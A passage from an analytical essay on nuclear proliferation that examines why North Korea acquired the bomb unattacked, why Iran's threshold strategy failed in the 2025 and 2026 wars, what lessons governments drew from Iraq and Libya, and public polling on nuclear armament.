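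Miller and Narang have a better objection, based on what North Korea's leaders expected. Defectors said that Kim Jong Il spent much of March 1993 in a military bunker, and he seems to have feared an American attack again in 2003. If a credible threat of war is enough to stop a nuclear programme, North Korea should have given way both times. It accepted a freeze in 1994, but only in return for substantial rewards, and it continued its programme in 2003.

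A second explanation is that South Korea decided against an attack. In 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, Park and Kidron (2026) compare South Korea with Israel, which bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and later attacked the Syrian and Iranian programmes. According to his memoir, the South Korean president Kim Young-sam learned of the American plan to strike Yongbyon in June 1994, summoned the American ambassador and protested to Clinton that a war would kill countless people. A later president, Roh Moo-hyun, wrote that he too had dissuaded the Americans from surgical strikes. Park and Kidron argue that South Korea chose restraint, and cite a leaked diplomatic cable in which Kim said, 14 years after the crisis, that a strike would have left everyone better off.

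Memoirs are weak evidence of who stopped a war. Clinton was still considering the strike when Carter's visit gave him an alternative, so he might have held back even if South Korea had not asked him to. South Korea's reluctance also had a lot to do with North Korea's artillery, memories of the Korean War and hopes of reunification. Still, fear of retaliation does not always prevent an attack. Israel's government went ahead with its 2025 campaign against Iran even though its planners expected heavy civilian casualties.

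China's role in shielding North Korea from sanctions is better documented than its role in preventing an attack. In 1993 and 1994 China obstructed sanctions at the United Nations because it feared that a North Korean collapse would send refugees across the border. It later voted for sanctions but enforced them loosely, and its trade with North Korea rose dramatically between 2006 and 2014. Narang calls this "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power protects a programme from outside pressure even if it dislikes the programme. He believes Chinese protection also helped prevent an American attack, but the incidents he and Miller describe are about sanctions.

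Narang also stresses that when the United States uncovered the enrichment programme in 2002, it feared that North Korea already had enough plutonium for several bombs. Destroying buildings at Yongbyon might not have destroyed that plutonium.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan could explain why the United States did not attack North Korea from 2003 to 2006, when they occupied much of the American army. They cannot explain 1994, when the United States was fighting no comparable war. Bombing one complex takes few ground troops, so the wars would have mattered mainly because a strike might have started a second Korean war. This explanation therefore also depends on the damage that North Korea could do.

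These factors may have worked together. In the earlier worked example, the dominant state would lose 270 if the weak state armed. Suppose that it would lose 100 in a war certain to end the programme. If artillery raised the war losses to 200, the dominant state would still attack, because 200 is less than 270. If hidden plutonium instead halved the chance of success, it would also attack, because the expected benefit of 135 is more than 100. With both, it would lose 200 for an expected benefit of 135, so it would not attack. If no factor was sufficient alone, a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

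### How surprising was it?

One lesson Miller and Narang draw is that scholars may have overrated the threat of preventive war. North Korea was among the poorest countries in the world, although statistical studies associate the bomb with at least moderate wealth. It had signed fewer nuclear cooperation agreements than Ireland or Portugal. Its engineers used published information to copy British reactors and a Belgian separation plant.

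Horowitz (2017), whom they quote, was less surprised because he thought a determined state should eventually be able to master 1950s technology. He conceded that by this reasoning there should be more nuclear powers than there are.

North Korea's chances of success were perhaps not so low, since about a third of the states that started weapons programmes succeeded. Miller and Narang accept that one outlier doesn't refute a theory about probabilities. The case most weakens the idea that poverty and bad government keep a state from building a bomb, since North Korea was both poor and badly governed. It weakens theories about preventive war less, because North Korea had several unusual protections against attack.

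Few other states could get the same protections. Hardly any have an American ally's capital within artillery range, and a state whose main regional enemy is Israel can't expect Israel to plead for restraint. Miller and Narang expect a few future proliferators to find a great power willing to protect them, and this may be easier now that China and Russia are both at odds with Washington.

North Korea also had the advantage of an early start. It built its reactor and separation plant without presenting them as part of a public energy programme, and strong international pressure began only when it was close to having material for a bomb. Debs and Monteiro expect modern surveillance to prevent other states from doing the same, while Miller and Narang think hidden programmes can still succeed. A state following this route today would need to have its fissile material before the crisis began and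 store it where bombs could not reach it.

### Was the programme an answer to American dominance?

North Korea first sought the bomb about thirty years before the Soviet Union collapsed, so American dominance cannot have been the original cause. But American power was a motive from early on, even before the United States became dominant. The Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until 1991. Moscow and Beijing both refused to help their ally build a bomb, which supports Wohlforth's point about unreliable patrons.

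American dominance may explain more about why North Korea finished developing nuclear weapons. After 2002 its officials cited American military action in Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq as reasons for needing them. These were convenient justifications, but Kim Jong Il's apparent fear of attack in 2003 suggests that the concern was also partly real. The 1990s fit Monteiro's argument less well, because North Korea was most willing to accept limits on its nuclear program when it was most isolated. Losing a patron seems to have made the bomb more attractive, but also, for a time, good relations with the only remaining superpower.

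North Korea is no longer isolated. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commander of American forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile-related technology with North Korea in return for help in its war against Ukraine. NPR's *South Korea ditches 'denuclearization-first' strategy. What will Pyongyang do next?* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has called denuclearisation "off the table" and said in July 2026 that North Koreans saw no way to protect their sovereignty without nuclear weapons. China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June 2026. Stallard (2026), in *Kim Jong Un is enjoying his new nuclear power*, contrasts the visit with Xi's previous one in 2019, when Kim was clearly the junior partner.

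North Korea's ruling party declared in February 2026 that the country's nuclear status was "irreversible and permanent", even though it had Russian and Chinese support. This is only weak evidence against the theory that North Korea originally wanted the bomb mainly because it lacked a patron, since the weapons now exist and have become a symbol of the Kim family's right to rule. Kim also has reason to doubt that the support will last, because Moscow and Beijing quickly turned towards Seoul in the early 1990s.

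### The arsenal in 2026

Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ by a factor of three. In August 2026 Trump said that Kim had 57 nuclear weapons. The next day South Korea's defence minister told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, as CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports. According to Hiru News, he later said that the figure came from private research organisations and that the military could not confirm it. The highest estimate, 150, comes from an analysis at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, which Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* describes.

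| Estimate | Warheads | Basis or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, May 2026 | About 50 | Outside experts, who put the fissile material at up to 90 warheads' worth |
| Trump, August 2026 | 57 | Public remark |
| Kristensen and Korda, January 2026 | About 60 | Fissile material for at least 90 |
| South Korean defence minister, August 2026 | 80–120 | Private research organisations |
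| Korea Institute for Defense Analyses | 130–150 | 115–131 uranium warheads and 15–19 plutonium ones |

Uranium accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the highest estimate, and it is harder to track than plutonium. Analysts can use overhead images to see whether a reactor is running and estimate roughly how much plutonium it makes, but such images show little about the centrifuges inside an enrichment plant. Analysts also have to guess how many warheads North Korea has assembled.

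North Korea is expanding production. The head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told Congress in April 2026 that the country was probably building another enrichment plant at Yongbyon. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that satellite images show work on a large new facility beside the main reactor. The Pentagon agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035.

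Kim has used the 2026 war on Iran to defend this policy. In a June speech to his party's Central Committee, he blamed the "gangster-like" greed of hegemonic forces for violent confrontations around the world, according to AsiaOne's *Kim says North Korea will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026). *Ким Чен Ын будет наращивать ядерный потенциал КНДР*, Kashevarova's report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, adds that he accused Washington of worsening a "bloody situation" in the Middle East. North Korean state media credit a "nuclear shield and sword" with protecting the regime from operations like the one against Iran, Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry* reports. Kim had already announced an "exponential" increase in weapons production in September 2023, well before the first of the two attacks on Iran.

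Trump has also treated Iran and North Korea differently. In August 2026 he said the United States could not let Iran have a nuclear weapon, but that Kim would "be fine as long as we have a smart president", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026). The institute's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026) reports that he also cut short a joint exercise with South Korea that month, calling such exercises an "inappropriate and hostile" signal to the North. In November Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet. Days later, Kim toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more bombs, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

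## Why did Iran's policy of stopping just short of a weapon fail?

While North Korea built a bomb, Iran spent more than twenty years improving its ability to build one without taking the last steps. Its leaders hoped to gain some of a nuclear arsenal's protection without provoking an attack. Israel and the United States attacked anyway in June 2025, and in February 2026 they began a larger war by killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

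### A deterrent in three parts

Iran had a secret programme to design and build nuclear weapons until 2003. The programme became public in 2002, and American forces invaded neighbouring Iraq the following spring. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) attributes Khamenei's decision to halt the programme to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. Iran then concentrated on enriching uranium, which it could defend as civilian, and reportedly tried to preserve parts of its earlier weapons work. Khamenei also issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) describes the view behind this policy, which was that the capacity to build a weapon would itself deter Iran's enemies. Stopping short of a weapon also suits a government whose members disagree about the bomb, because it postpones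 the decision.

Iran's deterrent had three parts: the nuclear option, a large force of missiles and drones, and a network of allied armed groups, including Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq and Syria. Hezbollah's rockets served roughly the same purpose as North Korea's artillery near Seoul, since they threatened an American ally's cities if anyone bombed Iran's nuclear sites. But the artillery belonged to North Korea's own army, while Iran relied on an ally that Israel could fight separately.

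The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By October 2023 Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. It already had some uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level sufficient for a crude device. American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not doing the main work needed to turn the material into a weapon.

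### Deterring with a bomb that does not exist

Matthew Fuhrmann developed the main theory of how the capacity to build a bomb might deter attack. His chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), treats this capacity as a deterrent in its own right. In his theory, a state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, which he calls deterrence by proliferation. It can also threaten to build one and use it on the attacker, or leave the attacker unsure whether it already has one. Success depends on three conditions: the state can produce fissile material, it has a great deal at stake, and its programme is not unambiguously meant to produce weapons. If the programme were unambiguously for weapons, the state's enemies would expect a bomb whether they attacked or not, and would have little reason to wait.

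An earlier statistical study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in disputes. But Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argued in 2017 that latency makes preventive pressure and coercion more likely. Waltz, who thought highly of real nuclear forces, called virtual ones "at best a shaky deterrent".

Tristan Volpe's theory of how states use nuclear latency to win concessions also bears on deterrence. A state with little nuclear technology cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while one that has nearly finished can make the threat but cannot credibly promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Volpe therefore expects latency to be most useful between these extremes, around the point where a state becomes able to produce fissile material, which Iran had gone well past.

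The disagreement can be expressed with two probabilities: u, the chance that a hedging state builds a bomb if its enemies leave it alone, and a, the chance that it builds one after they attack. If an enemy's loss from the bomb would be 270, as in the earlier worked example, attacking is worthwhile only if (u − a) × 270 is greater than its loss from carrying out the attack. A threat to build a bomb in revenge deters an attack by raising a, and a promise of restraint deters one by lowering u. Technical progress tends to raise both, so it can make an attack either more or less attractive. A state is safest if its enemies believe that it will stay unarmed if left alone and could still build a bomb after an attack.

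### Early success against Washington

Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst on Iran, tests these ideas on the period from Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 to Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Brewer's sources are official statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. These sources are better evidence of what Western governments feared than of what Iran's leaders thought, as Brewer partly acknowledges.

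For the first six months, the policy seemed to be working. Militias allied with Iran attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria 19 times in ten days before the United States responded, and its first reprisals hit minor targets. The militias had carried out more than 60 attacks by 19 November and 90 by 11 December. Washington also declined to censure Iran at the IAEA's board meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, and discouraged its European allies from doing so. Western diplomats said Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region.

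Iranian officials took this restraint as success. Just after the November meeting, Iran sped up its production of 60 percent uranium. In January the head of its nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had the ability to make nuclear weapons and had already "achieved such deterrence". Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the organisation, compared the programme to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

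Fear of an Iranian bomb was only one reason for American caution. President Joe Biden's administration also wanted to prevent a regional war, and hoped eventually for a new nuclear agreement and for normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. Brewer calls Washington an "easy target" for this kind of deterrence. American caution ended when a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024. The United States struck 85 targets on 2 February, and Iran had the militias in Iraq and Syria stop their attacks, which had numbered more than 170. Between January and March, Iran also slightly reduced its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, for the first time.

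Israel was much less cautious. On 1 April it bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus, killing seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missile programme and its foreign alliances. Iran replied on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the Guards officer responsible for protecting nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Iranian officials had never threatened so openly to build a bomb. Israel then destroyed air-defence equipment near one nuclear site but did not hit the site itself, and Iran's leaders may have concluded that the threat had worked.

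### The loss of the other two parts

Iran's April attack had also exposed the weakness of its missile force. Many missiles failed to launch, Israel and its partners shot down most of the rest, and those that got through were inaccurate. In June the IAEA's board censured Iran for the first time since 2022. Britain, France and Germany had decided to seek the censure with or without the Americans, who joined them to avoid a split.

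Over the next few months Israel took apart Iran's network of allies. By midsummer it had shattered Hamas as a fighting force. In September it detonated explosives hidden in Hezbollah members' pagers, then killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired some 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed twelve of the mixers Iran used to make solid missile fuel, along with its best air-defence systems. "Iran is essentially naked," an American official said. In December Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell, and Iran lost its only allied state in the region.

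Iran's leaders said much less about the nuclear threat in October than in April, even though their nuclear sites were in greater danger, and they pressed for diplomacy instead. When the Iranian press asked Eslami about leaving the NPT, he stressed how many steps it would take. This suggests that the leaders no longer trusted the threat, and Brewer infers that they had come to see it as an invitation to attack. Another possible reason for the change is that Masoud Pezeshkian, who became president after Ebrahim Raisi died in a helicopter crash in May, was more moderate than Raisi.

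Meanwhile, Iran was secretly moving closer to a weapon. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modelling, metallurgical research and work with explosives that could help Iran build one. By July the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key weapons work. In late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began to explore a crude device that it could finish faster. Brewer argues that the collapse of Iran's other defences pushed it towards a weapon. That fits the timing of the crude device, but the earlier research began before the worst losses, when, by Brewer's account, Iran's leaders were still confident.

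Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, starting a twelve-day war. It struck nuclear sites, scientists, missile forces and military commanders. The United States joined the war and bombed the main enrichment plants, but Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in deep tunnels.

### Capability or Washington?

Brewer concludes that "more nuclear capability correlated with less security for Iran". The correlation is real, but it comes from one country over less than two years, during which Iran was also losing its allies and air defences. Brewer also describes a cycle in which insecurity led Iran to rely more on its nuclear programme, and the programme's progress gave Israel more reason to attack.

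Comparing October 2024 with June 2025, when Israel attacked, helps separate the causes. By late October, Hezbollah was crippled and Iran was weeks from having weapon-grade uranium, yet Israel spared the enrichment plants. Brewer attributes this restraint to the Biden administration, which had urged Israel not to hit nuclear or oil sites and whose military aid Israel did not want to endanger. The Trump administration was willing to let Israel attack, which Brewer thinks was probably crucial. But the change of US administration was not the only difference, because Israel had also become more worried about Iran's weapons research and its plans to mass-produce missiles.

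These explanations are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Israel thought Iran had a 50 percent chance of building a bomb if left alone and a 20 percent chance after an attack. If an Iranian bomb would do Israel 270 units of harm, attacking would be worth 0.3 × 270 = 81. If war with Iran would do 50 units of harm and a break with Washington another 60, Israel would attack only with American consent. Even with consent, it would hold back if Iran's chance of building a bomb when left alone were only 30 percent, because attacking would then be worth just 27, or if a strong Hezbollah raised the harm from war to 100. On these figures, Iran's progress, its military weakness and American consent were all necessary for an attack.

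The case also counts against Fuhrmann's theory, though how heavily depends on the third condition. Iran could produce fissile material and had a great deal at stake. Israeli and American intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, so the programme was not unambiguously a weapons programme, and Brewer thinks deterrence should have worked. But the lack of an order may have mattered little to an Israeli government watching the research advance. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the threshold's ambiguity makes it an especially acute problem for intelligence agencies. If the condition depends on how an enemy reads ambiguous evidence, it is hard to say in advance whether a state meets it.

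Israel also seems to have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, or that it could do so undetected. In the terms used above, good intelligence kept *a* low. Events so far have supported the doubt that Iran would carry out its threat. Israel and the United States crossed the line Iran had drawn around its nuclear sites, but when the next war began, the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon, though it had lost access to the bombed sites and could not verify what had become of the uranium.

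Fuhrmann argued in 2025 that countries can sometimes gain some of the deterrent benefit of nuclear weapons without building them, and *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) revisits that claim. Iran's failure does not refute it, since one case cannot show that a policy never works, and Iran's early influence over Washington lends it some support. The failure gives more reason to doubt the policy for a government that needs protection from an attacker with excellent intelligence and little fear of retaliation.

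### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, during nuclear talks, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran and killed Khamenei and other senior officials. Trump said the aim was regime change, and he and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. In the preceding weeks, Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters.

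Iran was further from a bomb at the time of the second attack than it had been before June 2025, yet this attack was much larger. That does not fit a simple rule that more nuclear capability brings less security. Brewer attributes the timing to Iran's weakness, the protests, and fears that Iran was rebuilding its forces. Those reasons have more to do with the opportunity to bring down a hostile government than with how soon Iran could build a bomb.

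The government survived, and a clerical body chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz. In 2024 it had limited its retaliation for fear of provoking something worse, but it had much less reason for restraint once its enemies were trying to overthrow it. Brewer notes that its enemies' military superiority had kept Iran cautious only while their aims seemed limited.

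A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war. It required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, at a minimum, and it waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

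Since then the two sides have fought on a smaller scale. In November American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island several times, and Iran attacked American facilities in Bahrain and Kuwait. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out sending the uranium abroad under any deal. Ten days later talks had stalled over the stockpile and mediators were warning of renewed escalation, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). At the end of November Iran's foreign minister said a proposal to reopen the strait within two days was on the table, but on 2 December Trump said he was not looking for a deal.

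Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections seems to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now, but that Washington still aims to stop any Iranian nuclear programme, and that this is causing intense debate in Iran.

### The argument in Tehran

Iranians were publicly debating the bomb before either war. In October 2024 nearly 40 members of parliament asked the Supreme National Security Council to revise Iran's defence doctrine and permit nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Iranians debate whether it's time to develop nuclear weapons*. The news agency Tabnak put the question to its readers, and two-thirds of the 66,000 who answered were in favour. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is a poor guide to national opinion, but Tabnak is affiliated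 with Rezaei, who now runs the council.

After the 2025 war, 71 members of parliament sent a similar letter. They argued that Khamenei's fatwa covered the use of nuclear weapons, and that building and stockpiling them as a deterrent "is another matter", Iran International reported. Support for these letters had grown from about 13 percent of the 290-seat parliament to 24 percent. Khamenei, who halted the old weapons programme and issued the ruling against the bomb, has since died.

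Much of the debate is about leaving the NPT, which would end Iran's treaty obligation to accept inspections but would not commit it to building a weapon. Members have raised the idea repeatedly:

- In November 2025, after another censure by the IAEA's board, one member said that a decision might come within days, according to Iran International's *Iran weighs NPT withdrawal after IAEA censure* (2025). Iran did not withdraw.
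- A month into the 2026 war, the foreign ministry confirmed that parliament was considering withdrawal but insisted that Iran would not seek nuclear weapons, as Middle East Eye's *Iranian lawmakers review possibility of leaving Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reports.
- A member introduced a withdrawal bill that spring, weeks before the treaty's members met in New York to review it, according to Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.
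- In September lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board, the state broadcaster reported in Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).
- In mid-November a senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

Parliament is unlikely to settle the matter. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said in late November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership had decided, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran-based analyst of the nuclear programme, told DW that withdrawal has come up many times without becoming government policy, and that Iran still has no full consensus on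 it.

Threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be more useful to Iran, as a bargaining tool, than leaving it. Iran would have to give three months' notice, which would warn Israel and the United States before its obligations ended. It would then still have to recover its uranium, enrich it further and build a weapon while both countries, which have already attacked it, watched for those steps.

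## What did other governments learn from Iraq, Libya and Iran?

People who argue that a government on bad terms with Washington needs the bomb usually cite Iraq and Libya as well as Iran. Iraq gave up its nuclear programme in 1991, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. North Korea built the bomb, and nobody has attacked it. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that many states may conclude that nuclear weapons deter attack in a way conventional forces cannot.

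That comparison leaves out a lot. For more than fifty years after the Korean War, North Korea had not tested a nuclear bomb, and the United States did not attack it. Zimbabwe, Eritrea and Myanmar have been under American sanctions for years, and none has had nuclear weapons or been invaded. The comparison also oversimplifies the Iraqi and Libyan cases.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until it complied. The inspectors who arrived that spring found a far larger nuclear effort than outsiders had suspected. IAEA staff had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without learning that Iraqi engineers were building uranium enrichment equipment elsewhere. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a rushed attempt to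 make a single bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection.

Over the next few years the inspectors destroyed the nuclear equipment and removed the fuel. The other weapons were harder to account for, because in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock and kept such poor records that it could not later prove what it had done. Until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that year. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

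Saddam let doubts persist about whether Iraq still had banned weapons. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States might do if he kept inspectors out. In late 2002 he surprised his own generals by telling them that Iraq had none of the weapons. Many accounts therefore say he was bluffing Iran. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued in a 2020 article that much of the ambiguity was unintended. Each time Iraq admitted past cheating, it met more suspicion instead of relief, and frightened officials kept hiding things after Saddam ordered them to cooperate.

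In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented. Inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that the programme had ended in 1991, though Saddam had hoped to resume it once sanctions ended.

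A weak state could conclude from this either that it has to disarm where everyone can see it, as Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden programmes implies, or that disarming cannot satisfy an enemy that wants its government gone. American conduct before the war gives the second conclusion some support. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected lifting sanctions in return for compliance on weapons alone, and a 1998 law made Saddam's removal official policy. But Saddam's obstruction made it much easier to argue for war, and an Iraq that had cooperated since 1991 would have been harder to invade, even if some in Washington still wanted to.

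### Libya's bargain

Libya's programme was much less advanced than Iraq's had been. Muammar Gaddafi's government bought centrifuges from the Khan network in the late 1990s and later received drawings of a bomb. By 2003 it had assembled a few small groups of centrifuges but had enriched no uranium. It told the IAEA that it had taken no steps to assess the drawings. Perkovich writes that Libya "had no ability to make nuclear weapons".

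Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and negotiated secretly with the British and Americans for nine months. The threat of force was probably one reason for the approach, but Libya had already offered in 1999 to discuss its chemical weapons, and sanctions had hurt its oil industry. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, keep only shorter-range missiles and admit inspectors. Within weeks American aircraft were flying the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

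In return, the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Western oil companies came back. Nobody promised to defend Gaddafi, and he complained for years that the rewards were too small.

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Two days later, French, British and American forces attacked Gaddafi's troops, who had reached the edge of the rebel city of Benghazi. The intervention grew into a campaign that helped the rebels win the war. In October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels caught and killed him.

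A nuclear weapon would have been of little use to Gaddafi against a revolt in his own cities, but it might have made NATO governments more reluctant to bomb. Without their aircraft, the rebels would probably have lost Benghazi. However, the programme Libya gave up consisted mostly of purchases from a smuggling network that was about to collapse. To have a deterrent by 2011, Libya would have had to build and run an enrichment plant within about seven years, with few qualified engineers and with American intelligence watching.

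### What Pyongyang and Tehran said

North Korean and Iranian officials described Iraq and Libya as warnings. In April 2003, with American troops closing in on Baghdad, North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming through inspections "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it". On 22 March 2011, three days after the first strikes on Libya, a ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" that had tricked the country into lowering its guard. The day before, Khamenei told a crowd in Mashhad that Gaddafi had loaded his nuclear equipment onto a ship and delivered it to the West, and he contrasted this with Iran's refusal to retreat.

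North Korean officials also knew how weak the comparison with Libya was. In May 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, warned that Kim might end up like Gaddafi. The North Korean diplomat Choe Son Hui replied that Libya had merely "installed a few items of equipment and fiddled around with them".

These cases cannot have caused the original decisions, which came earlier. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT two months before the invasion of Iraq, and it had tested two bombs before the Libyan uprising. Iran had been enriching uranium to 20 percent for a year when Khamenei gave his speech. Officials who had already chosen their course had good reason to cite events that seemed to justify it.

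Governments' actions after each event don't point to one lesson either. Soon after the invasion of Iraq, Libya disarmed, Iran halted its weapons work and North Korea went ahead with its own. North Korea already had plutonium and could devastate Seoul, while Libya had neither protection. After Gaddafi's death, North Korea agreed to a short-lived freeze in 2012, and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015. Iran insisted on keeping thousands of centrifuges, which fits the view that Gaddafi's mistake was to hand over everything, but it had been refusing to give up enrichment for years before he fell.

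### Telling a lesson from an excuse

In a 1994 article on learning in foreign policy, the political scientist Jack Levy defined learning as a change in beliefs, or in confidence in them, that results from observing and interpreting experience. He distinguished this from using history to win support for a policy already chosen. Public statements are poor evidence of learning because a government would make them in either case.

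North Korea's statement is weak evidence that Libya's fate influenced its policy, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such an influence. If North Korea had a 90 percent chance of issuing the statement with the influence and an 80 percent chance without it, the statement raises the observer's estimate only to 53 percent. A policy change that requires a sacrifice can be stronger evidence. If the chance of that change was 40 percent with the influence and 10 percent without it, seeing the change would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 percent.

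Such a change might be a sudden increase in the budget for warheads, a test brought forward, or new rules about who can launch weapons if the leader dies. It would be more convincing if it came soon after the foreign event and broke with earlier plans, and if leaders gave the same reason in private records as in speeches. Historians have some such private records for Saddam's Iraq, but hardly any for North Korea.

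A law North Korea passed in September 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, so killing Kim would not necessarily prevent retaliation. South Korea's preparations to strike the North's leadership in a war are a likelier cause of this change than the fate of other rulers. Gaddafi had been dead for eleven years when the law passed, and South Korea had by then spent years making those preparations openly.

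### Build faster, hide better or do not start

The wars on Iran have produced at least three pieces of advice for would-be nuclear states. The first is to finish the weapon quickly. *The Day After the 12 Day War*, an article in Insight Turkey, supports part of the case for speed. It concludes that Iran's threshold strategy failed to deter Israel and the United States, and that Washington will not accept even a threshold capability in the Middle East. Madajian (2026), in *Washington's War in Iran Will Encourage Nuclear Proliferation*, goes further and argues that a state can reliably deter a nuclear-armed enemy only with its own bomb. But speed helps only a state that can finish before its enemies act, and Iran's progress gave Israel a reason to attack.

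A government might instead try to hide its programme better. North Korea managed to keep plutonium undetected, but Israeli and American spies discovered Iran's weapons research in 2024. The bombing may have made concealment easier in one respect, since it ended inspectors' access to the sites.

Small Wars Journal's *Why There Might Be No Nuclear Plenty* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Iran's experience. It argues that the sanctions, isolation and war Iran suffered would make any other government hesitate to start a nuclear weapons programme, and that drones may offer a cheaper way to threaten punishment. This is persuasive for a country that can live safely without the bomb, but less so for a government that expects an attack whatever it does, since Iraq had no nuclear programme when the United States invaded.

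Iran's experience may also have made bargaining less attractive. Chatham House points out that both attacks on Iran came while negotiations were under way. A government that wanted to trade away its programme would now have to worry about being attacked during the talks.

### Polls before and after the wars

Most of the public debate since the 2026 war has taken place in countries friendly to the United States. The best baseline comes from Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*. In an online survey in June 2023, they asked people in 23 countries whether they would approve if their government decided to build nuclear weapons, or more of them.

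| Country | Would approve, June 2023 | Later poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 79% | – | – |
| South Korea | 69% | August 2026: should the country have its own nuclear weapons? | 65% yes, 30% no |
| Turkey | 66% | July 2025: should Turkey start developing nuclear weapons? | 71% yes, 18% no |
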